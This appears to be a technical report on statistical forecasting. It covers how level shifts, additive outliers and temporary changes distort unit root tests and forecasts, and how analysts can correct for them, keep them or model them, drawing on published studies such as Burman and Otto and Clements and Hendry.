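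Balke and Fomby found no lasting shift in the growth of real output, but this is weak evidence against Perron on 1973, because their search could hardly have detected one. With their estimates for output growth, the estimated size of a shift in 1973 has a standard error of about 0.29 percentage points a quarter, so growth would have had to slow by about 3.5 percentage points a year to reach their critical value of 3. They also searched growth rates, so an output event they label "temporary" can change the level of output permanently. For example, they classify the fall of about 3 per cent in the second quarter of 1980 as an additive outlier in growth, which is a permanent loss in the level of output.

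### Additive outliers push the test the other way

Level shifts make a stable series look as if it has a unit root. Philip Hans Franses and Niels Haldrup showed in 1994 that additive outliers make a series with a unit root look stable. An outlier in a random walk produces a jump followed by an equal fall, which looks like a return to the mean.

In the simplest version of the test, with no constant or trend, the estimate of α is

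α̂ = Σyₜ₋₁Δyₜ / Σyₜ₋₁²

Suppose a random walk contains an additive outlier of size ω. In the next period, yₜ₋₁ is too high by ω and Δyₜ is too low by ω, so their product contains −ω². The other terms that the outlier adds average to zero. Each outlier therefore lowers the numerator by about ω², regardless of its sign or the level of the series.

For a random walk of 100 values that starts at zero and has shocks with a standard deviation of 1, the numerator of the t-statistic can't fall much below −50 without outliers. Five outliers of size 5 lower it by another 125. They also inflate the estimated size of the shocks, which makes the t-statistic less extreme, but not enough to offset the lower numerator.

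An analyst therefore has to classify the events correctly before testing for a unit root. *Large shocks in U.S. macroeconomic time series* reports a search for such events in data from 1860 to 1988, which found that most of the large shocks had temporary effects and only a few were permanent shifts. After adjustment for the large shocks, most of the series are consistent with a unit root. On this evidence, Perron's few breaks are real, but they don't show that ordinary shocks fade.

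### Occasional shifts and long memory

A long-memory series falls between a stable autoregression and a unit root, and the correlation between its distant values fades very slowly. In an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 between values one period apart and 0.001 between values ten periods apart. In a long-memory series, it might fall by only a quarter each time the distance doubles.

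Level shifts can produce much the same pattern. The amount m that a shift adds to the product of neighbouring values in Balke's formula is nearly the same for values ten or twenty periods apart, because most such pairs also lie on the same side of the shift. In a long series, the correlation at distance k is therefore about

(φᵏv + m)/(v + m)

With φ = 0.5, v = 1 and a mid-sample shift of only one standard deviation, m is 0.25. The correlation is 0.6 at a lag of one period, 0.23 at five, and still 0.20 at ten and twenty. If there are several shifts, values far apart in time are more likely to lie on different levels, so the correlation declines slowly at long lags, as it would under long memory.

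Haldrup, Kruse and colleagues (2012), in *Unit roots, nonlinearities and structural breaks*, review several models that mislead analysts in this way. One check is to subtract a separate mean for each segment and recalculate the correlations. In the Nile series, this removed most of the correlation between neighbouring years, which favours a shift. However, a drop in correlation does not prove that a shift occurred, because a genuine long-memory series also has long spells above and below its mean. A search will mistake some of these spells for shifts, and subtracting their means will lower the correlations too.

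A level-shift model forecasts that the series will stay at its new level, while a long-memory model forecasts a slow drift back towards the average of the whole series.

### Level shifts that arrive at random

So far, this report has treated level shifts as interruptions from outside the model. In 1990, Chung Chen and George Tiao proposed a model in which the shifts are themselves random. Haldrup and colleagues give a simple version, which changes only the shock to the level, vₜ, in the local level model. The shock is a random shift with probability p and zero otherwise. The level is constant when p is 0, and when p is 1 the model is the ordinary local level model, in which the level changes every period. Haldrup and colleagues describe a unit root as amounting to a level shift in every period.

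In this model, a level shift is a rare, large random shock. The dispute between Perron and his critics becomes a question about p, and the answer depends partly on how long the analyst observes the series. A series with two shifts in a century looks stable apart from two breaks, but if shifts continued at that rate for several thousand years, its level would wander without limit, like a random walk.

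Suppose the noise in each observation has a standard deviation of 1, and each period has a 2 per cent chance of a level shift whose size has a standard deviation of 5. The change in level, vₜ, then has a variance of 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. A local level model whose level moves a little every period, also with variance 0.5, has exactly the same autocorrelations. Both correspond to an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = 0.5, which puts half the forecast's weight on the latest observation.

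That forecast is a poor compromise when shifts are rare. In most periods it discards useful old data, and just after a shift it still gives half the weight to the old level. The sizes of the changes can reveal this problem, although the autocorrelations can't. Kurtosis measures how often extreme values occur, and excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution. The formula that Balke and Fomby use for rare shocks gives vₜ an excess kurtosis of 147. Adding the noise reduces this to about 6 for the period-to-period changes in the series, which is easy to detect in a long record.

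Treating past shifts as random also widens the prediction interval. Suppose the analyst knows the current level exactly and forecasts ten periods ahead. A model that treats past breaks as fixed makes no allowance for new ones, so its 95 per cent prediction interval is the current level plus or minus 1.96. But there is an 18 per cent chance of at least one new shift within ten periods, so that interval would contain the outcome only about 83 per cent of the time.

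## A jump in the latest observations

An unusual value harms a forecast most when it is the latest observation, because most models give that observation heavy weight. It is also hardest to classify at this point, the forecast origin (the last date whose observation goes into the forecast), because the only evidence is a single residual and all four test statistics equal that residual divided by σ.

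### Four forecasts from the same data

If the AR(1) series with mean 10 and coefficient 0.5 rises from 10 to 14 in the latest period, the forecasts follow the shape of the event the analyst assumes. For the next three periods, they are 10 throughout for an additive outlier; 12, 11 and 10.5 for an innovational outlier; 12.8, 11.96 and 11.37 for a temporary change; and 14 throughout for a level shift.

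In this example, mistaking an additive outlier for a level shift, or the reverse, causes an error of 4 at every horizon. Assuming an innovational outlier is the same as making no correction, because an ARIMA model treats every surprise as a random shock. That assumption is a natural default because here its forecast for the next period is at most 2 from the forecast for any other outlier type. According to its manual page, the *ts_outlier_identification* routine in the IMSL numerical software library labels an outlier in the last observation "unable to identify" and treats it as innovational.

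At longer horizons, this default is more accurate if the jump was temporary. Its errors grow from 2 to 3 to 3.5 if the series has moved to 14, but shrink from 2 to 1 to 0.5 if it has returned to 10.

The effect of leaving a jump uncorrected depends on the baseline. A random walk forecasts 14 at every horizon, which is correct after a level shift but wrong by 4 after an additive outlier. In the seasonal model for appliance sales, with θ and Θ both equal to 0.6, an uncorrected jump of 10 per cent raises the forecasts for the next eleven months by about 4 per cent and the forecast for the same month next year by about 8 per cent. The model treats part of the jump as a new level and part as a new seasonal pattern, so a misprint in one December can distort the forecast for the next.

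### What the next observation adds

The six residuals in the earlier example began with 4.2, 2.3 and 1.8. If the series stood at 10 before the event, its next three values were 14.2, 14.4 and 14.0. The table shows the test statistics as the data arrive.

| Observations from the event onward | Level shift | Temporary change | Innovational outlier | Additive outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 | 4.20 |
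| 2 | 4.79 | 4.57 | 4.20 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 5.10 | 4.77 | 4.20 | 2.73 |
| 6 | 6.20 | 5.16 | 4.20 | 2.73 |

One more observation almost rules out an additive outlier. If the shocks are normal and the coefficient and σ are known, half the difference between two squared statistics is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. After two observations, the likelihood ratio is about 2,300 to 1 for a level shift over an additive outlier and 14 to 1 for a level shift over an innovational outlier. The ratio for a level shift over a temporary change is still less than 3 to 1, and it reaches about 360 to 1 only at the sixth observation.

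The forecasts for the third period are 14.3 for a level shift, 12.8 for a temporary change, and 12.2 for both kinds of outlier. The two outlier forecasts are the same because an AR(1) uses only the latest value, now 14.4, which neither assumption changes. In an autoregression with six lags, the suspect value would affect the forecasts from six successive origins.

### Searching near the forecast origin

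*Forecasting time series with outliers* (Chen and Liu, 1993) studies events at or near the forecast origin. An outlier harms a forecast by biasing the model's coefficients and by partly carrying over into the forecasts, which is called the carry-over effect. Earlier work, including Ledolter's *The effect of additive outliers on the forecasts from ARIMA models*, had found that additive outliers far from the origin widen the prediction intervals but hardly change the point forecasts. The carry-over effect can be large when the outlier is close to the origin.

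Chen and Liu therefore recommend two steps. The analyst first estimates the coefficients and past events with their joint procedure, so that old outliers do not distort the model, and then searches the last few observations again with a lower critical value.

A lower critical value makes sense for a recent event because there is less evidence of it. In the AR(1) with coefficient 0.5, a level shift of 4σ has an expected statistic of 6 when five observations have followed it, but only 4 at the last date. With a critical value of 3.85, the Census Bureau's default for ten years of monthly data, the search would detect such a shift at the last date 56 per cent of the time. Lowering the critical value to 2.5 would raise this to 93 per cent, but would produce false alarms in about 1.2 per cent of ordinary months, or one or two in ten years of monthly forecasts.

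A false alarm is harmless if it only prompts the analyst to check the figure, but not if the program automatically removes the value as an additive outlier. Removing an ordinary 2.5σ shock from this AR(1) moves the next forecast 1.25σ in the wrong direction.

Chen and Liu also examine what happens when the search picks the wrong type. They conclude that combining forecasts with judgement may be justified because the type is hard to identify near the end of a series. Burman and Otto expected that forecasters would probably need to account for outliers in the latest year, but they did not base this on their tests.

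### When a correction pays

Suppose the analyst knows that the last value contains an additive outlier of size ω. Correcting it means replacing the value with the model's prediction, which also discards that period's ordinary shock. In an AR(1) with coefficient φ, the expected squared error of the next forecast is then

- σ² + φ²ω² without the correction;
- σ² + φ²σ² with it.

The correction improves the forecast whenever the outlier is larger than one standard deviation of a shock. This is the simplest case of a result in *Getting Back on Track* (Boug, Hungnes and Kurita, 2024), which compares ways of forecasting after extreme values. The paper also shows that the correction becomes less reliable as the run of extreme values gets longer, because the model predicts the undisturbed series from increasingly old data. In a random walk that ends with nine outliers, the last one must exceed three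 standard deviations of a shock for the correction to improve the forecast.

Boug and colleagues tested this on quarterly household consumption in Norway, using a model with six lags that links consumption to income and wealth. They treated the nine quarters from early 2020 to early 2022 as additive outliers, as innovational outliers, or as ordinary data. The table shows the typical error (root mean square, in per cent) in forecasting consumption up to mid-2024.

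| Last quarter in the data | Additive outliers | Innovational outliers | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2022, still disrupted | 5.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Second quarter of 2022, back to normal | 4.9 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

The additive correction barely improved on making no correction when the data ended with the disrupted quarters, but it cut the error by about 40 per cent when one normal quarter followed them. The innovational version did worst in both cases. It keeps the disrupted quarters from distorting the coefficients, but its forecasts still start from the disrupted values.

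These figures make the additive correction look better than it should, because Boug and colleagues already knew that consumption had recovered, which a forecaster in early 2022 did not know. The results also come from one country and one episode, with only eight or nine forecast errors for each model.

Their simulations use only additive outliers, so the additive model is correct by construction, but they also show how the size of the outliers affects the forecast error. When the last three outliers were 6 per cent, the typical error over eight quarters was 3.4 per cent with the additive correction, 4.1 per cent with the innovational one and 6.6 per cent with none. When those outliers were 8 per cent, the error was still 3.4 per cent with the additive correction, but it rose to 4.8 per cent with the innovational one and 8.1 per cent with none.

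### Why a shift in the mean makes forecasts fail

If the jump is a level shift, removing it is wrong, and leaving the model unchanged isn't much better. After a shift from 10 to 14, the AR(1) model's one-step forecasts stay 2 too low, as in the earlier example, and its forecasts for the distant future are 4 too low.

Michael Clements and David Hendry centred their account of forecast failure on this. Most forecasting models contain a fixed mean, trend or long-run relationship and predict that the series will return to it. Economists call these equilibrium-correction models. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, count almost all time-series regressions and autoregressions among them. They plot successive two-year forecasts of American output around the 2008 recession. The forecasts keep pointing back up towards the old path while output falls, so the chart looks like the spines of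 a hedgehog.

Other kinds of structural change bias forecasts less. Pesaran and Timmermann show in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* that an autoregression's forecasts remain right on average after its coefficients or the variance of its shocks change, provided the mean stays the same. Individual errors may still be larger.

### Devices that adapt quickly

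An intercept correction adds a recent residual to the model's forecasts to bring them in line with the latest observations. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, show that if the intercept changed once, before the forecast origin, adding the latest residual at every step removes the bias.

If the level moves all at once, the forecasts depend on which residual the analyst adds to the intercept. The AR(1) is yₜ = 5 + 0.5yₜ₋₁ + aₜ. When the level jumps from 10 to 14, the first residual is 4 and the later ones average 2. Adding the first residual to the intercept of 5 gives forecasts of 16, 17 and 17.5, which approach 18. That is a rise of 8 from the original level, twice the true shift. Those forecasts would be right if the jump were the start of a gradual move to 18. Adding the second residual instead gives the correct level of 14 at every horizon.

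Differencing is another option, because a model of period-to-period changes has no fixed level to return to. The simplest such model uses the last value as the forecast.

Both devices carry some of the latest random shock into the forecast. The table gives the expected squared error for the AR(1) with σ = 1, assuming that the analyst knows the coefficient and that any shift happened at least five periods ago.

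| Forecast | No shift: next period | No shift: distant future | After a shift of 4: next period | After a shift of 4: distant future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged AR(1) | 1.00 | 1.33 | 5.00 | 17.33 |
| AR(1) plus the latest residual | 2.00 | 5.33 | 2.00 | 5.33 |
| AR(1) plus the average of the last four residuals | 1.25 | 2.33 | 1.25 | 2.33 |
| Last value repeated | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |

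Correcting a forecast with the latest residual when no correction is needed doubles the expected squared error for the next period and quadruples it for the distant future. Using the average of the last four residuals increases the error much less, but for the first few periods after a shift, some of those residuals come from before it.

None of these methods can distinguish a level shift from an additive outlier. If 14 was a misprint and the series is still at 10, repeating the last value gives an error of 4, and adding the latest residual gives an error of 6.

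#### British wages and prices

Clements and Hendry measured the gains and losses using British data. They fitted models of earnings, retail prices and unemployment to data up to the end of 1979, then forecast up to three years ahead from every quarter until the early 1990s. The recession of 1979 to 1981 and the new government's policies may have changed the long-run relationship between the three variables. The table gives the errors for earnings in per cent. A negative average means the forecasts were too high.

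| Model | Average error, 4 quarters | Standard deviation, 4 quarters | Average error, 12 quarters | Standard deviation, 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium correction | −3.6 | 3.8 | −8.9 | 3.7 |
| Same, plus the latest residual | −0.9 | 4.4 | −3.2 | 12.2 |
| Same, plus the average of four residuals | −1.3 | 2.9 | −4.1 | 8.0 |
| Model in changes | −1.9 | 2.6 | −7.0 | 2.8 |

At four quarters, adding the average of four residuals reduced the typical error from 5.2 to 3.2 per cent, matching the model in changes. At twelve quarters, adding only the latest residual removed most of the bias but raised the typical error from 9.6 to 12.6 per cent. The model in changes had the lowest typical error at that horizon, 7.5 per cent. For retail prices, both corrections made the twelve-quarter forecasts worse.

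Clements and Hendry are more favourable to the corrections, reporting that with them the equilibrium model beat the model in changes by about 20 per cent at short horizons. But they add up the squared errors for all three series, and the errors for unemployment are by far the largest. At twelve quarters, unemployment accounts for about 95 per cent of the total, so the comparison barely reflects the errors for wages or prices.

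They also found that adding a constant correction to the unemployment equation made its errors much larger. The equation modelled changes in unemployment, so the correction accumulated in the forecast level. In a random walk that has just jumped from 10 to 14, for example, adding the residual of 4 at every step gives forecasts of 18, 22 and 26. A constant intercept correction is appropriate in a differenced model only if the growth rate itself has changed.

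### How much old data to keep

The analyst can also re-estimate the model on a shorter window of recent data. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* that including some data from before the shift can give better forecasts than starting the window at the shift. The earlier data bias the estimates but reduce their variance.

The trade-off is easy to calculate for independent observations whose mean has shifted by Δ. Suppose there are m observations after the shift and the analyst considers adding k from before it. Using only the recent data gives the estimated mean an expected squared error of σ²/m. Pooling all of them gives

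[kΔ/(m + k)]² + σ²/(m + k)

The pooled estimate is better when

Δ² < σ²(1/k + 1/m)

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the two averages, so old data help only when the shift is smaller than that standard error. With 4 observations after the shift and 20 before it, the limit is 0.55σ. Pooling reduces the squared error from 0.25σ² to 0.22σ² for a shift of 0.5σ, but increases it to more than 11σ² for a shift of 4σ.

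A shift that a search can detect is therefore usually large enough to justify dropping the old data when estimating the level. Near the limit, the analyst has too few data to measure Δ and so can't apply the rule reliably. Averaging forecasts from several windows is then a reasonable compromise.

A window of only twelve months is also too short to show which seasonal movements recur, though it can give the new level. If only the mean has changed, a step variable is better than a short window, because the model can still use the whole series to estimate the seasonal pattern and autoregressive coefficients.

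### A procedure for the latest value

When the last residual is unusually large, the analyst should

1. find out what happened, by asking the supplier of the data whether the figure is provisional or the definition has changed, and by checking related series;
2. keep the coefficients estimated from earlier data, and compute a forecast under each type of event that the cause allows;
3. give each type a weight, based on the cause and on how often each type has occurred in the series before;
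4. average the forecasts with those weights, and widen the prediction interval to cover the disagreement between them;
5. update the weights with each new observation.

The most useful fact about the cause of a jump is whether it has an end date. Suppose the AR(1) describes a shop's weekly sales, which have just risen from 10 to 14.2 because a rival has closed. The rival's staff say it will reopen next week, but there are rumours that it has closed for good. The analyst might give a weight of 50 per cent to an additive outlier (a forecast of 10 for next week), 25 per cent to a level shift (14.2), 15 per cent to an innovational outlier (12.1) and 10 per cent to a temporary change (12.94). The weighted average of these forecasts is 11.7.

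The interval around that average should be much wider than usual, because the forecasts differ and the last residual combines the event with that week's ordinary shock. With σ = 1, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 2.1, about twice the normal figure. Standard software doesn't widen the interval to account for this. IMSL's *TS_OUTLIER_FORECAST* forecasts the series without its outliers and then adds their estimated effects. In its worked example, the true level shift is 2.5 and the estimate is about 1.7, yet the program gives the same interval widths with the shift as without it.

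Sales the following week are 14.4. The analyst multiplies each weight by the probability density of this value under the corresponding type, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100 per cent.

| Type | Weight before | Density at 14.4 | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 50% | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| Level shift | 25% | 0.35 | 83% |
| Innovational outlier | 15% | 0.03 | 4% |
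| Temporary change | 10% | 0.14 | 13% |

The new weighted forecast is 14.0, which matches the shop's sales in the third week. The initial weights hardly affected this forecast, although they had made the previous one 2.7 too low. A manager who has to order stock before the second week's figures arrive should therefore see the separate forecasts as well as the average, because running out may cost more than having stock left over.

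If the cause is unknown and there is no time to investigate, combining simple methods is a sensible fallback. Castle and Hendry report simulations in which averaging the forecasts from an econometric model, a quickly adapting device and a simple autoregression often gave close to the smallest squared error one step ahead. They also point out that no known method protects a forecast against shifts that happen after the forecast is made.

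## Keeping, removing or modelling outliers

An outlier from years ago can still affect a forecast, because the forecaster estimates the model from the whole series. Some forecasters delete such values or replace them with more typical ones, while others keep them as evidence of what can happen. Forecasters can also keep the value and account for it with an indicator variable, such as the pulse in an intervention model, or use an estimation method that limits the influence of any one observation.

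### How an outlier gets into the forecast

An additive outlier carries over into the forecast and biases the model's coefficients. It also inflates the estimated variance of the shocks, which widens the prediction intervals.

In an AR(1) with coefficient 0.6 and σ = 1, an outlier of size 5 in the last observation moves the next forecast by 0.6 × 5 = 3 and raises its expected squared error from 1 to 10. This carry-over effect disappears after one ordinary observation. It fades more slowly in models that use more past observations. In an ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = 0.6, the same outlier moves the next forecast by 2, the forecast made one period later by 1.2, and the forecast made five periods later by 0.16.

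The bias in the coefficient comes from the same ratio that Balke used for level shifts, the average product of neighbouring values divided by the average squared value. An outlier of size ω adds ω²/n to the average square. It adds nothing, on average, to the product, because its neighbours are ordinary values that may be high or low. The estimate therefore tends towards

φv/(v + ω²/n)

where v is the variance of the undisturbed series. Here v is 1.56 and ω²/n is 0.25, so the coefficient falls from 0.6 to about 0.52. Five outliers of this size would reduce it to about 0.33. A level shift, by contrast, pushes the coefficient towards 1.

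Chen and Liu measured the bias and the inflated variance in their simulations of this model. The table compares estimates from a model that includes a pulse at the right date with those from a model that ignores the outlier.

| Size of outlier | Coefficient, with pulse | Coefficient, outlier ignored | Variance of shocks, with pulse | Variance of shocks, outlier ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
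| 4σ | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| 5σ | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 1.29 |

Chen and Liu describe the last two columns as standard deviations, but the numbers only make sense as variances. An outlier of 5 produces one residual of about 5 and another of about −2.5, which together add 0.31 to the average squared residual, close to the reported increase of 0.34. The standard deviation therefore rises from 0.97 to 1.14, which makes the prediction intervals about 17 per cent wider. The 0.74 reported for a critical value of 2.25 must be a variance too. The intervals would then contain about 91 per cent of future values, compared with 85 per cent if 0.74 were a standard deviation.

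The biased coefficient affects the point forecast much less. Once the 5σ outlier is no longer the latest value, leaving it uncorrected adds only about 2 per cent to the squared error of a one-step forecast, judging by the spread of the estimates in the simulations.

This is consistent with Ledolter's finding that an outlier far from the forecast origin mainly affects the width of the prediction intervals. In the ARIMA models he examined, the carry-over effect of such an outlier and the bias it caused in the coefficients together added little to the squared forecast error.

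Untreated level shifts and temporary changes do more harm. Trívez, in *Level Shifts, Temporary Changes and forecasting* (1995), found that they make point forecasts considerably less accurate. The loss of accuracy depended on the ARIMA model and on how long ago the event happened. They also affected the width of prediction intervals, regardless of the model or when the event happened.

A level shift is worse than an additive outlier partly because it moves the estimated mean much further. If a stationary series rises permanently by 4 after 40 of its 100 observations, long-range forecasts are 1.6 too low, whereas a single additive outlier of 4 moves the mean by only 0.04. A random walk has no fixed mean to distort, which is consistent with Trívez's finding that the model matters.

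Temporary changes can badly distort the coefficients. In Chen and Liu's simulations of a first-order moving average, an untreated temporary change of 5σ cut the average coefficient from 0.64 to 0.12. In that model a high value tends to be followed by a low one, and the temporary change added a run of high values that almost cancelled this pattern.

### The case for removal

Facebook's documentation for its forecasting program Prophet says that the best way to handle outliers is to remove them. Prophet forecasts a series as the sum of a trend whose slope can change, seasonal patterns and holiday effects. In one example, daily visits to a Wikipedia page include a block of bad data in 2010. Prophet fits the bad values by bending the trend. The central forecast looks reasonable, but the forecast intervals are far too wide because they allow for equally sharp bends in the future. In another example,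 a few extreme values in June 2015 distort the seasonal pattern, so the error recurs every year.

Prophet's documentation recommends deleting the outliers, including all of 2010 in the first example, and fitting the model to the series with a gap. That is clearly right for bad data. However, if the 2010 figures had been genuine, the wide forecast intervals would have been a crude but reasonable warning that traffic can change abruptly.

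Hyndman's *tsclean* describes an R function that replaces each outlier with a point on a straight line between its neighbours, after removing the seasonal pattern if there is one. *Detecting time series outliers* (Hyndman, 2021) applies the function to daily gold prices that contain a typing error. The function finds the error and replaces it with 495 dollars, which is close to the true price.

*Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, the textbook by Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, warns against replacing outliers without thinking about why they occurred. Replacement is acceptable if the values are errors, or if nothing similar will happen in the forecast period.

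Sometimes a recorded value is correct but doesn't measure what the forecaster needs to predict. When a shop runs out of a product, sales drop to zero even though customers still want it. *Forecasting interrupted time series* (Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar, 2024) notes that forecasters commonly replace sales in such periods with an estimate of what demand would have been. This makes sense for a manager deciding how much to order, but an accountant forecasting revenue should keep the zeros unless the shop has fixed its supply problem.

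Replacing an outlier also makes the uncertainty look too small, because the program treats an estimate as a real observation. Suppose an analyst replaces 10 of 100 independent observations with the series mean. Those ten now have residuals of zero, so the estimated standard deviation is about 5 per cent too low. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar point out that marking the values as missing avoids this false precision. The intervals then stay wide until there are enough new data to narrow them.

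### Explaining the outlier with a variable

Adding a pulse for a single date has almost the same effect on the forecast as deleting the observation, because the pulse fits that observation exactly. Unlike deletion, the pulse also gives an estimate of the event's size with a standard error, and the analyst can use the pulse again if the event recurs.

Packt's *Modeling outliers as special events*, part of a guide to Prophet, models outliers by entering them as if they were holidays. Prophet then fits the trend and seasonal pattern as though those dates had been ordinary, and attributes the rest of each outlier's value to the holiday effect. The guide suggests this for events the forecaster does not expect to repeat, such as a large marketing campaign. But the method is at least as useful for events that repeat on known dates. A drinks company that has measured the effect of one World Cup can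 include that effect in its forecast for the next.

Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar consider an intervention model a good choice when a few variables can describe the event. It keeps the seasonal pattern estimated from past data, unlike a model that adapts quickly and gives old observations little weight. However, it assumes that the series will return to its old behaviour afterwards, so the intervals may be too narrow if the event has a lasting effect.

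Burman and Otto object to adding an indicator for every outlier a search finds. They argue that a model should have a definite number of parameters, but the number of indicators depends on an arbitrary critical value. An outlier close to that value may also enter the model one quarter and drop out the next. They prefer to use indicators only for outliers with a known cause, though they also included some large ones they couldn't explain.

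### The case for keeping

SAS's *In Defense of Outliers* (2010) acknowledges that removing outliers gives a simpler model and a smoother forecast, but warns that this smoothness is dangerous. Unusual things have happened before and will probably happen again, so removing them makes the future look more predictable than it is.

This argument is strongest when the forecaster has to prepare for bad months as well as predict the average one. Suppose a shop's monthly sales vary around a steady mean with a standard deviation of 1. About once every 30 months, an unexpected bulk order adds 8. The manager wants enough stock to last through either 95 or 98 per cent of months. For each approach, the table shows how much stock the shop would hold above ordinary average sales and how often it would run out.

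| Treatment of past bulk orders | Extra stock, 95% target | Months short | Extra stock, 98% target | Months short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1.6 | 8.2% | 2.1 | 5.3% |
| Kept, assuming a normal distribution | 3.1 | 3.4% | 3.9 | 3.3% |
| Modelled as occasional events | 2.1 | 5.0% | 7.7 | 2.0% |

With the bulk orders removed, the shop runs out more than twice as often as the 98 per cent target allows. Keeping them in a normal model leaves the manager with too much stock for an ordinary month and far too little for a bulk order. The model in the last row gives the right answer because it describes ordinary sales and bulk orders separately.

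When the cause of an outlier is known, Forecast Pro, a forecasting software company, suggests splitting the series into two streams of demand and forecasting each one. The forecaster can then remove bulk orders, for example, from the history of ordinary sales and still include them in the forecast.

It is hard to estimate how often these events happen. The shop would expect four bulk orders in ten years, but a record with four of them is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about one to ten per decade. Keeping past outliers therefore shows that extreme months are possible, but gives only a rough idea of how likely they are and no information about events larger than any in the record.

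#### Outliers or ordinary extremes?

A search for outliers may flag values that are ordinary for a series with heavy-tailed shocks, where extreme shocks are more common than in a normal distribution. Chen and Liu's procedure can't distinguish such values from outliers.

Student's t distribution is a common model for heavy tails. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails, and so more frequent extreme values. With five degrees of freedom, about 0.9 per cent of shocks exceed a critical value of 3.85 when the analyst estimates σ from the median absolute deviation, compared with 0.012 per cent of normal shocks. In ten years of monthly data with these t-distributed shocks, an outlier search would therefore remove about one ordinary shock.

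Removing extreme values makes forecast intervals too narrow, especially those with high nominal coverage. If the analyst deletes every value beyond the critical value and then assumes a normal distribution, a 95 per cent interval contains about 93 per cent of future values. A 99 per cent interval contains about 97 per cent, so the series falls outside it almost three times as often as it should. With a critical value of 3, the figures drop to 92 and 96 per cent.

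It's hard to tell from testing the distribution whether outliers came from a few isolated events or from a process that will keep producing them. Aston (2006), in *Modeling macroeconomic time series via heavy tailed distributions*, simulated 100 series with normal shocks and added three additive outliers to each. The t distribution generally had the better AIC, a standard criterion for choosing between models, even though the ordinary shocks were normal. Without the added outliers, the normal distribution generally had the better AIC. The AIC can therefore show that a series has too many extreme values for a normal distribution, but not which kind of source produced them.

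The forecaster has to decide from the cause of an outlier whether to keep, remove or model it. A severe winter, for example, is likely to come again even if the forecaster cannot say when. It is also possible to remove too much. According to Burman and Otto, the default settings of X-11, an older seasonal-adjustment program, treat perhaps 10 per cent of observations as outliers, and they doubt that the process behind a series breaks down that often.

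### A test on sixty series

Burman and Otto also tested whether adjusting for outliers improves forecasts in practice. They used the 60 monthly Census Bureau series whose outliers they had tried to explain, and held back the last 36 months of each. They then

1. fitted an ARIMA model to the remaining data and forecast the next three months;
2. adjusted the data for additive outliers with test statistics above 3, refitted the model and forecast the same three months;
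3. added three months of data and repeated both steps, until they had forecast all 36 months.

Fifteen series had no outliers at this critical value. In 30 of the other 45, the average absolute error was no larger after the adjustment. Burman and Otto write that it was more than 1 per cent larger in only eight. Their summary table lists 15 such series, but that count probably includes every series that got worse by any amount. They concluded that adjustment is usually worthwhile and rarely harmful.

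The evidence for a benefit is weaker than that suggests. The error did not change in four of the 30 series, so adjustment helped in 26 and hurt in 15. If adjustment made no real difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12 per cent of the time. Many of the series also respond to the same weather and strikes, so the 45 results are not independent.

The results differed considerably between parts of the economy.

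| Type of series | Series with outliers | Error no larger after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Retail and wholesale sales | 9 | 9 |
| Construction | 14 | 10 |
| Foreign trade | 7 | 5 |
| Manufacturers' shipments, stocks and orders | 15 | 6 |

Adjusting for outliers never made forecasts worse for the retail and wholesale series, which Burman and Otto describe as very smooth, but it did for most of the manufacturing series. They note that the manufacturers' stock figures are of lower quality than the shipment figures. A plausible explanation is that genuine outliers stand out more clearly in a smooth series, so a search for outliers produces fewer errors. Burman and Otto did not test this, and with so few series in each group, the pattern could be partly luck.

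They looked for other characteristics that might predict which series would benefit. Neither the number of outliers nor the change in the stability of the seasonal pattern was related to the improvement. A better Ljung-Box result after adjustment was only weakly related to a smaller forecast error, with a correlation of 0.24. Adjustment could also make the residuals look worse. For exports to Britain, the Ljung-Box statistic rose from 29 to 56, and a value above about 35 suggests that the model has missed a pattern.

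Adjusting for outliers lowered the seasonal moving-average coefficient in almost three-quarters of the series, so the modelled seasonal pattern could change faster. Outliers add noise, and a model fitted to noisier data gives less weight to recent observations and more to a long average. Removing outliers can therefore reveal a gradual change in the seasonal pattern.

#### What the test measured

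Burman and Otto removed the outliers from the data before comparing the forecasts with it, because no forecast could be expected to anticipate them. This is fair if the outliers were unpredictable. In construction, however, most were sharp falls between December and February. A builder planning for winter needs to know about such falls, but a comparison with adjusted data gives no credit to a model that allows for them.

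They also tested only point forecasts. SAS's argument for keeping outliers is mostly about the range of possible outcomes, so a lower average error doesn't refute it. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar argue more generally that comparing errors can't show which method to use when some methods try to forecast what will happen and others what would have happened without the disruption.

#### Indicators and a lower critical value

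Burman and Otto repeated the test with indicator variables for the outliers that had a known cause or appeared in every run. This also gave errors no larger than before in about 30 of the 45 series. In a direct comparison, one method was better in 23 series and the other in 18, but their text and table differ on which was better. Either way, the difference is small. They saw a practical advantage in using indicators for seasonal adjustment, because the list of outliers stays the same at every update and the published figures should need smaller revisions.

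Burman and Otto also tried a critical value of 2.5. In 36 of the 60 series, the search found no more outliers with 2.5 than with 3. In another 21 it found extra outliers, and the forecasts were better with 2.5 in 15 of these and with 3 in six. In the remaining three series, the search found more than 20 outliers in at least half the runs, which was more than the program could handle. Burman and Otto still recommended 3, pending more research.

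By contrast, Forecast Pro recommends correcting outliers sparingly, having a forecaster review each one, and setting a very high threshold if the correction has to be automatic. The two recommendations fit different situations. Burman and Otto's comparison leaves out the three series where the low threshold failed completely. A company that forecasts thousands of products without reviewing them can't leave out such cases, and nobody would notice if the program removed 20 ordinary months.

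No characteristic predicted who would benefit, so Burman and Otto suggest that forecasters repeat this kind of test on their own series. The forecaster holds back recent data, makes a sequence of forecasts with and without the adjustment, and compares the errors. With 36 months the result will be noisy, so a small difference is a poor reason to change method.

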